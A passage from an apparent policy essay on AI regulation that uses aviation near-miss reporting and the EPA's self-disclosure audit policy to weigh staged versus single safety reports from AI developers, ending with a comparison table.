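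NASA removes details that would identify the people involved. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a fine or a licence suspension, unless the case involves a crime or an accident or the pilot has committed another violation in the previous five years. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year. This shows that people will report in large numbers when it protects them, but nobody knows what share of their mistakes they report.

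*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that US airlines from 1990 to 2007 improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. If AI is similar, an ambiguous interim report may change little unless someone is responsible for following it up.

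The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy is closer to AI regulation because it deals with companies. Since 1995 the agency has reduced penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Under the 2000 version, a company generally has 21 days from discovering a violation to disclose it and 60 days to correct it. If the company found the violation through systematic checks, the agency waives the entire punitive part of the fine; otherwise, it waives 75%. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify.

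Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, compared facilities' disclosures under this policy with their enforcement histories. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced certain enforcement measures, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit the inequality, because enforcement raises the expected penalty for hiding a violation and immunity lowers the penalty for admitting one. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, used hazardous waste data and found that facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected later. She warned that companies might disclose strategically to reduce future inspections.

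*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations companies disclosed under the policy with those the agency found itself, and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively small. An AI regulator could similarly receive many interim reports about small problems and few about the dangers it most needs to know about, so a high number of reports would not prove that the scheme was working.

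Later evidence was more encouraging. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that disclosed violations later improved their compliance and had fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals. Companies chose whether to disclose, so these studies cannot fully separate the effect of the policy from differences between companies. An AI developer also risks more by disclosing than most of the companies and pilots did, because they could usually correct a mistake and carry on, while a developer that admits a severe danger may have to delay its main product.

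### When each schedule does better

The conditions below are inferences from the models and these other industries. They apply to a developer that would tell the truth in a single report, since staging cannot prevent disclosure that would not have happened anyway.

| Condition | Favours staged reporting | Favours a single report |
|---|---|---|
| Use of early news | The regulator can limit internal use or help with safeguards | The regulator can act only at release, or not at all |
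| Response to an early admission | Mild at first, with limits set by law | Open to escalation under political pressure |
| Penalty for correcting a report late | Low enough that admitting still costs less than hiding | High enough to make hiding the cheapest plan |
| Chance of discovering a lie | Rises because more staff or auditors see the results | Stays low at every stage |
| Early tests | An alarm is often right, and the first response is more testing | Most alarms are false, and each brings costly restrictions |
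| Developer's interests | Similar bias on internal use and release | Much stronger resistance to limits on internal use |
| Future dealings | Both sides expect to deal with each other over later models | The developer or the officials may soon be gone |
| Cost of reporting | Small compared with the harm possible during internal use | Large, or with a serious risk of leaks |
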